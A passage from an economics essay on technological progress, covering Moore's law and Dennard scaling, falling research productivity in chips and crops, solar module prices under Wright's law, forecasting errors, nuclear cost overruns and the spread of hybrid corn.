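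The early figures are rough, and estimates of the same machine's speed can differ by a factor of three, but that hardly matters beside a seven-trillion-fold fall in cost since 1850. A more serious worry is that errors could build up each time Nordhaus joined one speed test to another, which he had to do because no single test suits both an adding machine and a PC. As a check, a colleague had a PC do a trillion additions and 100 billion multiplications. This direct comparison showed the PC to be 470 billion times as fast as a person, compared with 410 billion in the series built from the joined tests.

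### Moore's law

Computing had already been getting cheaper at this pace for two decades when Gordon Moore, head of research at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor, published his forecast for chips. A chip is a piece of silicon that carries many transistors (electronic switches) and the wires between them. Putting more components on one chip spreads the cost of the silicon and its package, but it also raises the chance that a defect ruins the whole chip. At any given time, the cost per component is therefore lowest at a particular number of components per chip. Moore (1965), in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, put that number at about 50 and expected it to double every year, reaching 65,000 in 1975.

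Moore made his forecast by drawing a line through five data points, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*. The forecast held up, and in 1975 he slowed the predicted rate to a doubling every two years. He credited the progress so far to better photolithography (printing circuit patterns with light), larger wafers (the discs of silicon from which manufacturers cut chips), better processing and "circuit and device cleverness". Companies also used Moore's law as a target when planning their research, so the steadiness of the trend partly reflects how much they were willing to spend.

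The first processor on a chip had 2,300 transistors in 1971, and Intel's Pentium 4 had 42 million in 2000. *Accounting for Growth in the Information Age* gives the growth rate as 34 percent a year. This rate is continuously compounded, a convention economists often use for chips. Under this convention, doubling every two years is a growth rate of 35 percent a year, although the transistor count rises by 41 percent each year.

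### Why smaller transistors stopped getting faster

For about thirty years, shrinking a transistor also made it faster and less power-hungry. Robert Dennard and his colleagues at IBM set out the rule in 1974. The power that a transistor uses for switching is proportional to

capacitance × voltage² × frequency,

where capacitance is the charge needed per volt. Suppose engineers cut a transistor's length and width by 30 percent. It then takes up half the area, so twice as many fit on a chip. Its capacitance falls by 30 percent. If engineers also cut the voltage by 30 percent, the transistor can switch about 40 percent more often, and its power changes by a factor of

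0.7 × 0.7² × (1/0.7) = 0.49.

Twice as many transistors, each using half the power, produce the same heat from the same area. This is Dennard scaling.

It ended in the mid-2000s because engineers could no longer cut the voltage. A transistor switches on above a threshold voltage, which has to fall along with the supply voltage. As the threshold falls, the current that leaks through when the transistor is off grows exponentially, according to *Power Challenges May End the Multicore Era*. The insulating layer inside each transistor had also become too thin. Leakage through this layer becomes serious when it is less than seven atoms thick, according to Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026). With the voltage fixed, the calculation above becomes 0.7 × 1 × (1/0.7) = 1. Each transistor then uses as much power as before, so a chip with twice as many gives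 off twice the heat.

In 2007 manufacturers switched to other insulators, such as hafnium oxide, and transistors kept shrinking. But clock speeds stopped rising, and designers used the extra transistors to put several processors (cores) on each chip. Extra cores speed up only the work that programmers can divide among them. If a quarter of a program has to run step by step, no number of cores can make it more than four times as fast. *Power Challenges* used models to project that chips would become 3.7 to 7.9 times as fast over the ten years from 2008, even on programs well suited to many cores. Doubling in speed with each of the five chip generations expected in that time would have made them 32 times as fast.

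### Eighteen times as much research

Transistor counts kept growing through all this, but the growth required more and more research. Bloom and colleagues collected the research spending of 30 semiconductor companies and 11 makers of chip-making equipment, and found that the effective number of researchers rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. They assumed that chip density grew a steady 35 percent a year over the same period, so research productivity fell 18-fold, or by 6.8 percent a year.

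Companies such as IBM and Samsung do many kinds of research, so the result depends on how much of their spending is counted as semiconductor research. The narrow measures weight each company's research spending by the share of its patents that concern semiconductors. The broad measure does this only for conglomerates and counts all research spending by specialists such as Intel. Two rows also halve the weight of conglomerates and of companies that focus on memory or other chips. Beta in the table is the yearly fall divided by 35.

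| Research counted | Fall in research productivity | Fall per year | Beta | Extra effort per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 8-fold | 4.8% | 0.14 | 10% |
| Narrow, conglomerates halved | 11-fold | 5.6% | 0.16 | 12% |
| Main estimate | 18-fold | 6.8% | 0.19 | 14% |
| Broad, conglomerates halved | 26-fold | 7.6% | 0.22 | 16% |
| Intel alone, narrow | 347-fold | 13.6% | 0.39 | 31% |
| Intel and AMD, narrow | 352-fold | 13.6% | 0.39 | 31% |

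The Intel figure is extreme because Intel was three years old in 1971 and did only 0.4 percent of the industry's research. The later growth in its research partly reflects its rise within the industry, and its first processors drew on work that other companies had paid for. The rows for the whole industry are better evidence of how much harder the work became.

### A steep fall with mild diminishing returns

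With a beta of 0.19, each doubling of chip density raises the effort needed to keep up the pace by a factor of 2^0.19, or 1.14. Density doubled about 21.5 times between 1971 and 2014, and 21.5 increases of 14 percent multiply to 18. The effort needed rose this much because density doubled many times in a short period, though no single doubling was much harder than the one before.

In the law of motion, research productivity falls each year by beta times the growth rate of the technology. For chips that is 0.19 × 35, or nearly 7 percent a year. For the American economy as a whole, beta is above 3 but technology grows by only about 1.5 percent a year, so research productivity falls by about 5 percent a year. It fell faster in chips because density grew so much faster, even though each percentage gain in density made the next only slightly harder. Bloom and colleagues suggest that the chip industry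 accepted this decline because so many other industries wanted better chips.

By a rough estimate from the law, if the industry had kept its research staff at the 1971 level, density would have grown about a thousandfold by 2014, and its growth would have slowed to about 9 percent a year. Density actually grew about three-million-fold. The thousandfold and 9 percent estimates assume that lambda is 1. If lambda is 0.75, research productivity fell by 5.1 percent a year and beta is about 0.15.

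With beta below one, the conclusion depends on whether progress is measured in percentages or in absolute amounts. Productivity rose more than 100,000-fold when measured as transistors added per researcher. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* comment on the study calls it unsurprising that doubling a density already millions of times higher takes more researchers than doubling the original one. But the percentage measure seems more useful, because most chip users benefit from proportional improvements. If a computer needs a thousand times as many transistors for its next noticeable improvement, adding a fixed number helps little.

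Bloom and colleagues call their output measure density, but their data are transistors per chip, and chips have also got bigger. Transistors per square millimetre grew by nearer 26 percent a year from 1971 to 2014, which would put beta at about 0.26, still a mild value. Some of the progress attributed to researchers in the calculation may also have come from manufacturers gaining experience as they made more chips. In many industries, costs fall as cumulative production grows.

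### Which measures still compound

The number of transistors in the largest chips is still following its old trend. AI chips now have over 200 billion, according to *Too cheap to matter* (2026), which implies growth of about 34 percent a year since 1971. But manufacturers increasingly sustain this growth by using more silicon per chip. The 1971 processor measured about 12 square millimetres, while the largest AI chips consist of two pieces of silicon with a combined area of about 1,600.

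Growth in transistor density has slowed sharply. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, began volume production of its "2-nanometre" generation in 2025. According to Shape of Code, these names stopped describing any physical size around 2014. TSMC says the N2P version of this generation fits 15 percent more transistors into a given area than N3E, a version of the previous generation. Its next process, A16, adds up to 10 percent more. At 15 percent per generation, density would take five generations to double.

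The 2-nanometre generation started about two years after N3E, so density is growing by roughly 7 percent a year. If research effort is still rising at its old rate of nearly 7 percent a year, the law of motion now implies a beta of at least 1, several times the estimate for 1971 to 2014. The earlier estimate is therefore not a safe basis for predicting how more research would affect density today.

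The cost per transistor may no longer be falling. That cost depends on the price of a wafer and the number of transistors on it, and manufacturers don't publish wafer prices. TrendForce (2025) cites one report that a 2-nanometre wafer costs 10 to 20 percent more than a 3-nanometre one and another that it costs over 50 percent more. With 15 percent more transistors per wafer, the first report implies a change in cost per transistor of between −4 and +4 percent, and the second a rise of at least 30 percent. The reports differ mainly on the price of the 3-nanometre wafer, which is about $20,000 in one and $25,000 to $27,000 in the other. Both are consistent with a price of about $30,000 for the 2-nanometre wafer, as is Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's 2nm process will reportedly get another price hike*. In 1965 Moore expected the cost per component to fall by nine tenths in five years.

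Memory slowed even earlier, which limits the benefit of faster arithmetic when a processor has to wait for data. *The Future of Memory* (2025) reports that the cost per byte of DRAM, a computer's main working memory, has been flat for over a decade. SRAM, the fast memory on the processor, has stopped shrinking. Each SRAM cell stores a bit in a pair of circuits that must match closely, and when their parts are only a few dozen atoms across, small manufacturing errors spoil the match. Ordinary logic circuits tolerate such errors better because each stage restores the signal. According to *Exstill* (2026), 7-nanometre chips held only about a fifth as much SRAM per square millimetre as ideal shrinking from 65 nanometres would have allowed.

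The cost of computing on general-purpose processors has fallen more slowly since 2005. *Twenty-first century progress in computing* (Coyle and Hampton, 2023) extends Nordhaus's approach to 2022 by matching standard speed tests with retail prices. Its logarithmic rates are equivalent to annual falls in cost of 36 percent in 2000–05, 19 percent in 2005–15 and only 3 percent in 2015–22. The last figure averages four tests, one of which showed costs rising. Without that test, the fall is about 9 percent a year, still the slowest since the Second World War.

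Graphics processors, which do many simple calculations at once, did better. They were designed for video games but also suit AI, which mostly involves multiplying large tables of numbers. Coyle and Hampton's figures imply that their performance per dollar rose by 39 percent a year from 2006 to 2015 and by 21 percent a year from 2015 to 2022. For AI chips, Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar* puts growth at 49 percent a year between early 2023 and the end of 2025, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 36 to 66 percent. Comparing only the first and last values in the series gives about 40 percent. These gains exclude improvements in AI software, which reduce the computing needed for a given result.

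AI chip performance is still compounding at about the old pace, though the record covers only three years. Much of the gain probably comes from designs that devote more of the chip to the arithmetic AI uses, and cheaper transistors cannot account for most of it. Designers will eventually run out of chip area to reassign. The quoted performance is a theoretical peak, which programs limited by memory bandwidth do not reach.

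A new factory for the most advanced chips costs more than $20 billion. TSMC's budget for three in Arizona was over $65 billion in 2024, according to *Photons = Tokens* (2026). A single machine that prints the finest patterns with extreme ultraviolet light costs around $200 million. Bloom and colleagues' measure counts research spending at the companies that make such machines but not the cost of building factories, so their 18-fold figure misses part of the rise in the cost of continuing Moore's law.

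### How far away the physical limit is

In 1961 the IBM physicist Rolf Landauer derived the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information, k × T × ln(2), where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature in kelvin. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10^−21 joules. The H100, an AI chip that Nvidia announced in 2022, can perform about 10^15 operations a second on 700 watts, or 7 × 10^−13 joules per operation. Even if each operation has to erase a thousand bits, the chip uses more than 200,000 times the minimum. On that assumption, its energy efficiency could in principle double about 18 more times, whereas the best lamps have less than one doubling left.

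Silicon transistors are unlikely to get close to that limit because they need a far higher voltage to switch reliably. An industry roadmap cited in *The Post-Silicon Semiconductor Era* (2025) forecasts that conventional silicon transistors will reach a fundamental size limit between 2026 and 2028, because the gate can't control the current properly in a smaller device. Its main candidates to replace silicon in the current-carrying part of the transistor are carbon nanotubes and sheets of material a few atoms thick. Factories would have to make billions of these transistors per chip, with almost no defects, to achieve the remaining doublings.

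## Solar cells and costs that fall as production grows

Most solar cells, like most chips, are made of silicon, and their price has been falling since the 1950s. Manufacturers sell the cells in sealed panels called modules, priced per watt of power the modules produce in full sunlight. A watt cost $256 in 1956, according to *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015). The first practical use of solar power was on the satellite Vanguard I in 1958.

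| Year | Price per watt (2025 dollars) | Average fall per year since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 1956 | about 2,600 | |
| 1980 | about 30 | 17% |
| 2013 | 1.1 | 10% |
| 2025 | 0.15 to 0.27 | 11 to 15% |

The first three prices are from Farmer and Lafond, adjusted for inflation. The 1980 price was calculated backward from their average rate of decline. The last row comes from Dardour, Ayres and Zamora (2026), in *Renewable power generation costs in 2025*, a report by the International Renewable Energy Agency. Its prices range from those of high-efficiency modules to those of bifacial modules, which catch light on both sides and have most of the market. The cheapest type sold for $0.07 in early 2026.

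No single survey covers the whole period, so Our World in Data's *Solar photovoltaic module price* (2025) combines three sources to reach back to 1975, using European prices from 2010. The last row of the table also switches to European prices, so the rate since 2013 is approximate.

Better conversion of sunlight explains little of the fall in price. The first silicon cells, made in 1954, turned about 6 percent of sunlight into electricity, and the best modules now on sale convert nearly 25 percent, about four times as much. Over the same period the price fell at least 9,000-fold. Nearly all the rest of that fall came from cheaper materials and manufacturing, so the physical limit on efficiency restricts the price of solar power much less than it restricts lamps.

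### Wright's law

In 1936 Theodore Wright, director of engineering at the aircraft maker Curtiss-Wright, plotted the labour cost of an airplane against the number built. On logarithmic scales the points fell close to a straight line. The general form, now called Wright's law or the experience curve, is

cost = a × (cumulative production)^(−b),

where cumulative production is everything made so far, a is a constant and b sets the steepness. (Wright used the average labour cost of all the planes built to date, according to *An Analysis of Progress Curve Conceptual Advances and Progress Curve Uses*, a US Air Force thesis. Using the cost of the latest plane instead gives the same b once production is large.)

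Each doubling of cumulative production multiplies the cost by 2^(−b). For solar modules, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) puts b at 0.38, which means each doubling multiplies the cost by 0.77, a 23 percent drop. Earlier studies found an average drop of about 20 percent. At the 23 percent rate, ten doublings, or roughly a thousandfold increase in cumulative production, would lower the cost of a module from $1 to 7 cents.

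### Time or production

Cost might instead fall by a steady percentage each year, however much the factories make. This is Moore's law applied to costs. A government can make solar power cheaper by buying more of it if Wright's law holds, but can only wait for the cost to fall if Moore's law does.

Past data rarely separate them, for a reason first pointed out by the researcher Devendra Sahal. Suppose cumulative production grows exponentially, as Q₀ × e^(g × t). Put that into Wright's law and

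cost = a × Q₀^(−b) × e^(−b × g × t).

Cost falls steadily at the rate b × g. With b at 0.38 and g at 26 percent a year, it falls by about 10 percent a year, as the cost of solar modules did between 1980 and 2013. Either law fits such a record perfectly.

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested six forecasting formulas on 62 technologies, including chemicals, computer hardware and energy. The data series were 10 to 39 years long. For each one, they fitted every formula to the data up to a past date and compared its forecasts with what followed.

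| Formula | What cost depends on | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wright | Cumulative production | Best overall |
| Wright, lagged | Cumulative production a year earlier | Close to Wright |
| Moore | Time | Slightly worse at long range |
| Goddard | This year's production | Worst at short range |
| Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen | This year's and cumulative production | Worse at long range |
| Nordhaus | Time and cumulative production | Dropped for erratic forecasts |

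The last formula comes from William Nordhaus, whose histories of lighting and computing appear above. It fitted past data well but its forecasts were poor, which suggests that the data were insufficient to estimate the effects of time and production separately.

The remaining five formulas performed similarly. Forecast errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between formulas. Nagy and colleagues also tested Sahal's explanation and found that in almost every case cumulative production had grown roughly exponentially, and the measured b was close to the rate of cost decline divided by the growth rate of production. The small advantage of Wright's law is therefore weak evidence that production matters more than time. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* reports an equally small advantage, and finds that when one law forecasts too low a cost, the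 other usually does too.

### How wrong the forecasts are

Farmer and Lafond asked how far off a forecast is likely to be. They treated the logarithm of cost as a random walk with a trend. Each year it moves by the average trend plus a random shock, and the shocks never wash out. For a forecast h years ahead, based on m past yearly changes, the expected squared error is about

K² × (h + h²/m),

where K is the size of a typical yearly shock. The first term is the build-up of future shocks. The second comes from misjudging the trend, and it dominates when the record is short. With five past changes and a 20-year horizon, the terms are 20 and 80.

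They tested this on 53 technologies, with 6,391 forecasts of up to 20 years. Errors grew with the forecast horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted, because a year of unusually fast or slow progress tends to be followed by another like it. After allowing for that, they estimated a 5 percent chance that solar modules would cost as much in 2030 as in 2013.

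Their figures imply a central forecast for 2025 of about $0.34 per watt in 2025 dollars, with a 95 percent range of roughly $0.07 to $1.70. The actual figure of $0.15 to $0.27 was below the central forecast and within the range, but the range was so wide that the actual figure was likely to fall within it.

Better technology also doesn't explain all of the surprise. Dardour and colleagues report that Chinese manufacturers had built too many factories and often sold modules near or below the cost of making them. Part of the recent fall in price is therefore a transfer from the manufacturers' shareholders to buyers, and that part could reverse.

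Way, Ives and colleagues (2022), in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, forecast the costs of solar power, wind, batteries and electrolysers (machines that make hydrogen from water). They used a version of Wright's law with random shocks, which Lafond and other researchers had already developed and tested on about 50 technologies. They forecast what each technology would cost if a given amount were built, but not how much would be built.

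Their approach has held up so far. World solar capacity rose from roughly 720 gigawatts at the end of 2020 to 2,393 at the end of 2025, or 1.7 doublings. With b at 0.38, cost should have fallen by 37 percent. The average cost of building a large solar farm fell by 38 percent, from $1,069 to $667 per kilowatt, according to Dardour and colleagues' figures. The match is partly luck, since 0.38 is an estimate for modules and a solar farm also needs land, cables and labour. Way and colleagues also forecast the cost of solar electricity, giving a 95 percent range of about $2 to $40 per megawatt-hour in 2050 if the world builds quickly. The average for new solar farms had already fallen from $408 in 2010 to $44 in 2025.

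The models used to advise governments on climate policy did much worse. Way and colleagues collected 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of solar systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. The projections averaged 2.6 percent a year and none reached 6 percent, but costs actually fell by 15 percent a year. Many of these models set a minimum for solar costs, and actual costs repeatedly fell below it.

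Solar power is a favourable case, though. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of such methods, describes a similar test on six energy technologies, in which forecasts from both experts and formulas underestimated how fast costs would fall. Across Farmer and Lafond's wider set of technologies, progress at long horizons was slightly slower than forecast.

### When production stops compounding

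Under Wright's law, cost falls by the same percentage each time cumulative production doubles, but each doubling requires making as much as in all previous production combined. Doublings come at regular intervals while annual production grows exponentially, but take longer and longer once it levels off.

This is close to happening in solar power. The world added 511 gigawatts in 2025, only 4 percent more than in 2024. If additions stayed at 511 gigawatts a year, the next doubling of capacity would take 4.7 years, the one after that 9.4 and the third 18.7. Each doubling would still cut the module price by 23 percent, but the yearly fall in price would shrink from about 8 percent now to 1 percent after 33 years. If additions grew by 2 percent a year for a very long time, the yearly fall would settle at about 0.8 percent.

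Someone who saw only the prices might conclude that engineers were running out of ideas or approaching a physical limit. Neither need be true, because the gain per doubling has not changed. In fact Wright's law is a version of the law of motion from the first section. Let A be 1/cost, Q cumulative production and P yearly production. Then A grows at the rate b × P/Q, and Q is proportional to A^(1/b), so

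(1/A)(dA/dt) = constant × A^(−1/b) × P.

If production replaces research effort, lambda is 1 and beta is 1/b, or 2.6 for solar modules. Steady production therefore gives the same curve as steady research, one that slows but has no ceiling. The beta of 2.6 isn't comparable with the 0.19 for chips, which is based on a count of researchers.

Way and colleagues mention some evidence that progress does not slow when a technology saturates its market. If so, costs depend on time, and solar modules will keep getting cheaper at the same pace even if sales level off. The next ten or fifteen years of solar prices could test the two laws better than most of the historical series, in which production hardly ever stopped growing.

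Cheaper modules also reduce the cost of a solar farm less than they used to. In the countries Dardour and colleagues examined, modules and inverters (which convert the current for the grid) now make up only about 35 percent of that cost on average. The researchers expect the full cost to fall by 39 percent between 2025 and 2030, then by only 14 percent in the following five years.

### Nuclear power and the choice of technologies

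Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 because their costs showed no statistically significant fall. The 13 included nuclear electricity, crude oil, petrol, cane sugar and American corn. They said openly that they did this because they wanted to study technologies that improve. But they selected the technologies using each one's full record, including the years they then forecast. A forecaster in 1970 could not have known which technologies to leave out. Their error ranges therefore apply to a technology that is known to keep improving, and are too optimistic for one that might not.

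Nagy and colleagues used whatever data they could find that covered at least ten years of both cost and production. Products that failed early would rarely have such a record. The three main studies also share an author, J. Doyne Farmer, and draw largely on the same database, so their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent results would be.

Way and colleagues write that costs have stayed roughly constant for the "vast majority of technologies". Adjusted for inflation, coal costs about what it did in 1890, because better mining has only made up for poorer deposits. Equipment for capturing carbon dioxide has not become cheaper in 50 years of commercial use.

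Costs can also rise with experience, as they did for nuclear power. In the 1970s nuclear power grew about as fast as solar power has recently. Yet the cost of electricity from new American plants generally rose two- or threefold over the following decades, and for much of that time forecasts were only about a third of the actual cost. When construction of Hinkley Point C in England was approved in 2016, its developer EDF expected to spend £18 billion. By 2024 it expected to spend £31 to 35 billion, adjusted for inflation, with the first reactor starting no earlier than 2029. South Korea, which built similar reactors one after another, is the exception usually cited.

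Part of the rise in nuclear costs paid for safety, so a kilowatt-hour from a later plant was not quite the same product. Construction methods may also matter. Factories make solar modules by the million, while builders assemble each reactor on site over many years and often change the design. But Way and colleagues caution that modular design explains only a small part of why some technologies improve faster than others. Wright's law can describe nuclear power if b is negative, but the law does not determine the sign of b.

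### Whether production causes the fall

Even where cost fell as production grew, the growth in production may not have caused the fall. Lower prices also raise sales, and therefore production. Dardour and colleagues estimate that each 1 percent fall in the cost of a solar system raises yearly installations by 1.34 percent. Suppose outside research cuts the price by 10 percent a year and manufacturers learn nothing from experience. Sales would then grow by about 13.4 percent a year, and a plot of price against cumulative production would give b = 10/13.4, or 0.75, which could be mistaken for learning that cuts the price by 40 percent with each doubling of production.

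Their regional figures show that such a plot can mislead. The cost of a solar system fell by 49 percent per doubling of capacity in Europe, 22 percent in China and 15 percent in Brazil. European installers are unlikely to have learned three times as fast as Brazilian ones. China has over 90 percent of the world's capacity for making solar equipment, so much of Europe's saving came from production elsewhere.

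Thompson (2012) points out in *The Relationship between Unit Cost and Cumulative Quantity* that Wright did not call his result a learning curve. Wright offered three possible explanations for it. An obvious alternative to learning is that larger factories lower costs. When Nagy and colleagues compared formulas, Goddard's, which includes only the current scale of production, did nearly as well as Wright's. Way and colleagues accept that experience does not lower costs directly and treat it as a convenient stand-in for research and other effort.

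A fair test of whether experience lowers costs requires production that rises for reasons unrelated to price. American arms production in the Second World War comes close, because the government's orders depended on the war. Economists who studied it attribute about half of the fall in costs to accumulated experience and half to a trend over time. If the fall in solar module costs splits the same way, a doubling caused by subsidies alone would cut costs by about 12 percent, rather than 23.

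## Crop yields

The cost of American corn did not fall significantly in Farmer and Lafond's data, but an acre of corn now yields about seven times as much as it did in the early 1930s. Economists have counted some of the research behind that rise.

The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) has published corn yields since 1866. For the first 70 years they hardly changed, averaging about 26 bushels per acre (1.6 tonnes per hectare, at about 25 kg a bushel), according to Nielsen's *Historical Corn Grain Yields in the U.S.* (2023). Yields rose by 0.8 bushels per acre a year from about 1937 and have risen by 1.9 a year since the mid-1950s. A straight line explains 93 percent of the variation since 1956. USDA's *Crop Production 2025 Summary* (2026) gives a record yield of 186.5 bushels per acre for 2025. In November, USDA forecast 179.6 for the 2026 harvest, according to AgriNews' *USDA confirms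 lower corn yields* (2026).

Growth since the 1950s has therefore been additive, and the same 1.9 bushels is a smaller percentage of each larger harvest.

| Yield (bushels per acre) | Reached around | 1.9 bushels as a percentage | Years to double at 1.9 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1950 | 4.8% | 21 |
| 80 | 1970 | 2.4% | 42 |
| 160 | 2010 | 1.2% | 84 |
| 186.5 | 2025 | 1.0% | 98 |

If yields had grown by 4.8 percent a year since 1950, an acre would now produce about 1,300 bushels.

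### The slow spread of hybrid corn

The rise began when farmers switched to hybrid seed. Breeders make a hybrid by crossing inbred lines of corn, and the offspring are more vigorous than their parents. In 1917–18 the plant breeder Donald F. Jones invented the double cross, which combines four inbred lines in two rounds of crossing and produces enough seed to sell at a reasonable price. Seed saved from a hybrid crop performs worse, so farmers have to buy new seed every year, which let seed companies profit from their research even without a patent.

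*The Impact of the 1936 Corn Belt Drought on American Farmers’ Adoption* (Sutch, 2011) dates the first commercial sales of hybrid corn to 1925. By 1933, about 15 years after their invention, hybrids covered only 0.1 percent of U.S. corn land, but by 1960 they covered 96 percent.

Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, fitted a logistic curve to the spread of hybrids in each state and district. He attributed differences in when the curves started, how fast they rose and where they levelled off mainly to profit. As he explained in *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation* (1960), a later summary, the double cross was a method for developing new varieties, and breeders had to repeat the work for each region's climate and pests. Good hybrids reached the Corn Belt, the main corn-growing region of the Midwest, in the early 1930s, but the South only in the mid-1940s. Seed companies went first to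 places with a lot of corn, where they could sell the most seed.

Once good hybrid seed was on sale, how fast farmers switched to it depended on how much they stood to gain. In Iowa, hybrids went from 12 to 88 percent of corn land in about four years, while in parts of the South this took about twice as long. Hybrids raised yields by a similar percentage everywhere, so they added more bushels where yields were already high. In the dry western parts of Kansas, Nebraska and South Dakota, they levelled off at 30 to 60 percent of corn land, because on the poorest fields the extra grain did not pay for the seed.

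Griliches put the yield advantage of hybrid corn at 15 to 20 percent. Sutch objects that none of the sources for this figure covered 1932 to 1936, when the first farmers switched. He argues that hybrids had no clear economic advantage before 1937, and that early buyers were responding to a campaign by the agriculture department. Its head, Henry Wallace, had founded the largest hybrid seed company. Then the drought of 1936 showed that one experimental hybrid could withstand dry weather. Sales jumped, and the seed companies spent some of the proceeds on research that produced better hybrids.

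Sutch's objection weakens Griliches's account of the first few years more than it weakens Griliches's explanation of why Alabama followed Iowa. It also shows that research effort and technology are hard to separate in the data, because research improved the seed and seed sales then paid for more research.

### Why yields kept rising after the switch

An advantage of 15 to 20 percent over a 26-bushel crop is only about 5 bushels. Most of the increase in yields since then has come from better hybrids, fertiliser and machinery. Newer hybrids can grow closer together without falling over, but crowded plants need more nitrogen, and closer rows leave no room for horses, so farmers had to use machines instead. Farmers needed all three, and Sutch concludes that nobody can divide the credit among them.

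A field trial gives some idea of how much seed contributed. In 1989 and 1990 the seed company Pioneer planted 41 of its varieties, introduced between 1934 and 1989, in adjacent fields in Iowa. Yields rose by an average of 1.16 bushels for each year of introduction. That is about 60 percent of the national trend, but Pioneer grew every variety in modern conditions, which suit modern seed. Some older varieties may also have done badly because pests had overcome their resistance since they were introduced. If so, the trial overstates how much seed improved.

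Sutch finds that yields of wheat, cotton, potatoes and several other crops began to rise at about the same time as corn yields. American farmers did not grow those crops from hybrid seed on any large scale, so something else must have helped. He credits cheap synthetic ammonia, which made nitrogen fertiliser affordable.

In the mid-1990s farmers began planting corn genetically modified to resist insects or tolerate weedkillers. Some seed-industry experts promised average yields of nearly 300 bushels per acre by 2030. Nielsen finds little or no change in the yield trend, which would put the 2030 average at about 190. He explains that these traits protect a plant's yield potential but don't raise it. The traits may still have kept yield growth from slowing.

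### How much research it took

Bloom and colleagues measured research productivity for four American crops from 1969 to 2009. Their narrow count of research covers only plant breeding and genetic modification. The broad count adds work on protecting crops, such as developing pesticides.

| Crop | Effort, seed only | Research productivity, seed only | Effort, with crop protection | Research productivity, with crop protection |
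|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corn | up 23-fold | down 52-fold | up 5.3-fold | down 12-fold |
| Soybeans | up 23-fold | down 19-fold | up 7.3-fold | down 5.8-fold |
| Wheat | up 6.1-fold | down 12-fold | up 2.0-fold | down 3.8-fold |
| Cotton | up 11-fold | down 3.8-fold | up 1.7-fold | up about 1.7-fold |

Research effort on corn seed rose 23-fold, while the percentage growth rate of corn yields fell by a factor of about 2.3. Multiplying the two factors gives a 52-fold fall in yield growth per unit of research effort.

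Readers of such results disagree over whether to measure gains in percentages or bushels, according to an essay published by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. For corn, progress per researcher fell by either measure, and the choice affects only the size of the fall. The yearly gain in bushels stayed roughly constant while research effort rose 5-fold or 23-fold, so the number of bushels added per researcher fell by about the same factor.

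Diminishing returns were also far steeper than in chips. Corn yields roughly doubled over the 40 years, and by the end the same percentage gain took 12 to 52 times as much research. That implies a beta of roughly 4 to 6. For chips, each doubling of density raised the research needed for the same percentage gain by only 14 percent.

The broad count seems fairer, because pesticides also raise yields, which Bloom and colleagues use to measure output. The narrow count may also exaggerate the rise in effort, because private soybean breeding grew from a very small base and a 1970 law gave American breeders stronger rights over new plant varieties. Neither count includes research on machinery or farm management, which also raised yields, or foreign research such as the Mexican programme that produced the short, sturdy ancestors of many American wheats.

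Another difficulty is that Bloom and colleagues compare each year's research with yield growth over the following five years, but hybrid corn took much longer to reach most farms. A longer lag would make little difference if research grew steadily, because it would match the same yields with an earlier part of a similar trend, but it would matter more if research grew in bursts.

### Why cotton was different

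Under the broad count, cotton research became more productive because research effort rose 1.7-fold while the percentage growth rate of yields rose about 2.8-fold. Bloom and colleagues do not explain why yield growth sped up, but pest control is a likely reason. Cotton yields were stagnant around 1970, when the boll weevil, a beetle that feeds on cotton buds, was still common across the South. In 1978 the government and growers began a programme that eventually eliminated the weevil from nearly all American cotton land. Cotton that makes its own insecticide followed in 1996.

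Most of the spending on the weevil went on traps and spraying rather than research, so it could raise yields without adding to measured research effort. Yields were also barely growing at first, so even a modest recovery made the growth rate several times higher. The faster growth did not last. According to USDA, the 2025 yield was 856 pounds per acre, slightly below the 2007 yield.

Cotton is therefore weak evidence that research in general had become more productive. Even for cotton, research productivity falls if only seed research counts.

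### What else changes a yield

Weather can hide years of progress. Drought left corn yields 22 percent below trend in 2012 and 30 percent below in 1901. In June 2026, USDA forecast a winter wheat yield of 46.8 bushels per acre, down from 54.9 in 2025 (*Crop Production*, 2026). The autumn forecast that gave Iowa a record corn yield put Illinois 14 bushels below the year before, AgriNews reports, although the two states have access to much the same technology. Bloom and colleagues smooth the yields to remove most of these swings.

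Older statistics can understate the effect of a drought because they give yields per harvested acre, which excludes fields that farmers abandoned. In Kansas in 1936, farmers harvested only a small part of their corn, mostly where the drought had been less severe.

Average yields also depend on which land is planted. American farmers planted about 40 percent less corn in the late 1960s than in the early 1930s. If they gave up their worst fields, that would have raised the average yield without any new technology. The area has since grown again, to nearly 99 million acres in 2025, which probably held the average back. However, movement of corn between states cannot explain the main pattern. Egli (2008), in *Comparison of Corn and Soybean Yields in the United States*, studied three high-yield and three low-yield states. Average corn yields changed very little from 1866 to 1930, then rose rapidly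 in all six states between 1950 and 2005.

When corn is expensive relative to fertiliser, farmers apply more fertiliser and get higher yields without any improvement in technology. But high corn prices also encourage them to plant poorer land, which lowers the average yield.

Flat yields can also hide progress. Sutch cites the historians Alan Olmstead and Paul Rhode, who argue that yields stayed level for the first 70 years of the record, before 1936, because improvements in farming offset forces that were pushing yields down.

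### Research that keeps yields from falling

Insects, weeds and fungi evolve, so a resistant variety or an effective pesticide may stop working. In 1970 a new strain of a leaf fungus destroyed about 15 percent of the American corn crop, because most hybrids shared a genetic trait that made them vulnerable. Breeders then had to replace the trait just to get back to the earlier yield. Agricultural economists call such work maintenance research. It rose from roughly 35 percent of American research on particular farm commodities in 1986 to 41 percent in 2008, according to Sparger, Heisey and colleagues, in *Is the Share of Agricultural Maintenance Research Rising?*

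In the law of motion, technology stays at its current level if research stops. Crop yields would instead decline, because other organisms adapt to the crops. Transistor designs do not stop working for this reason.

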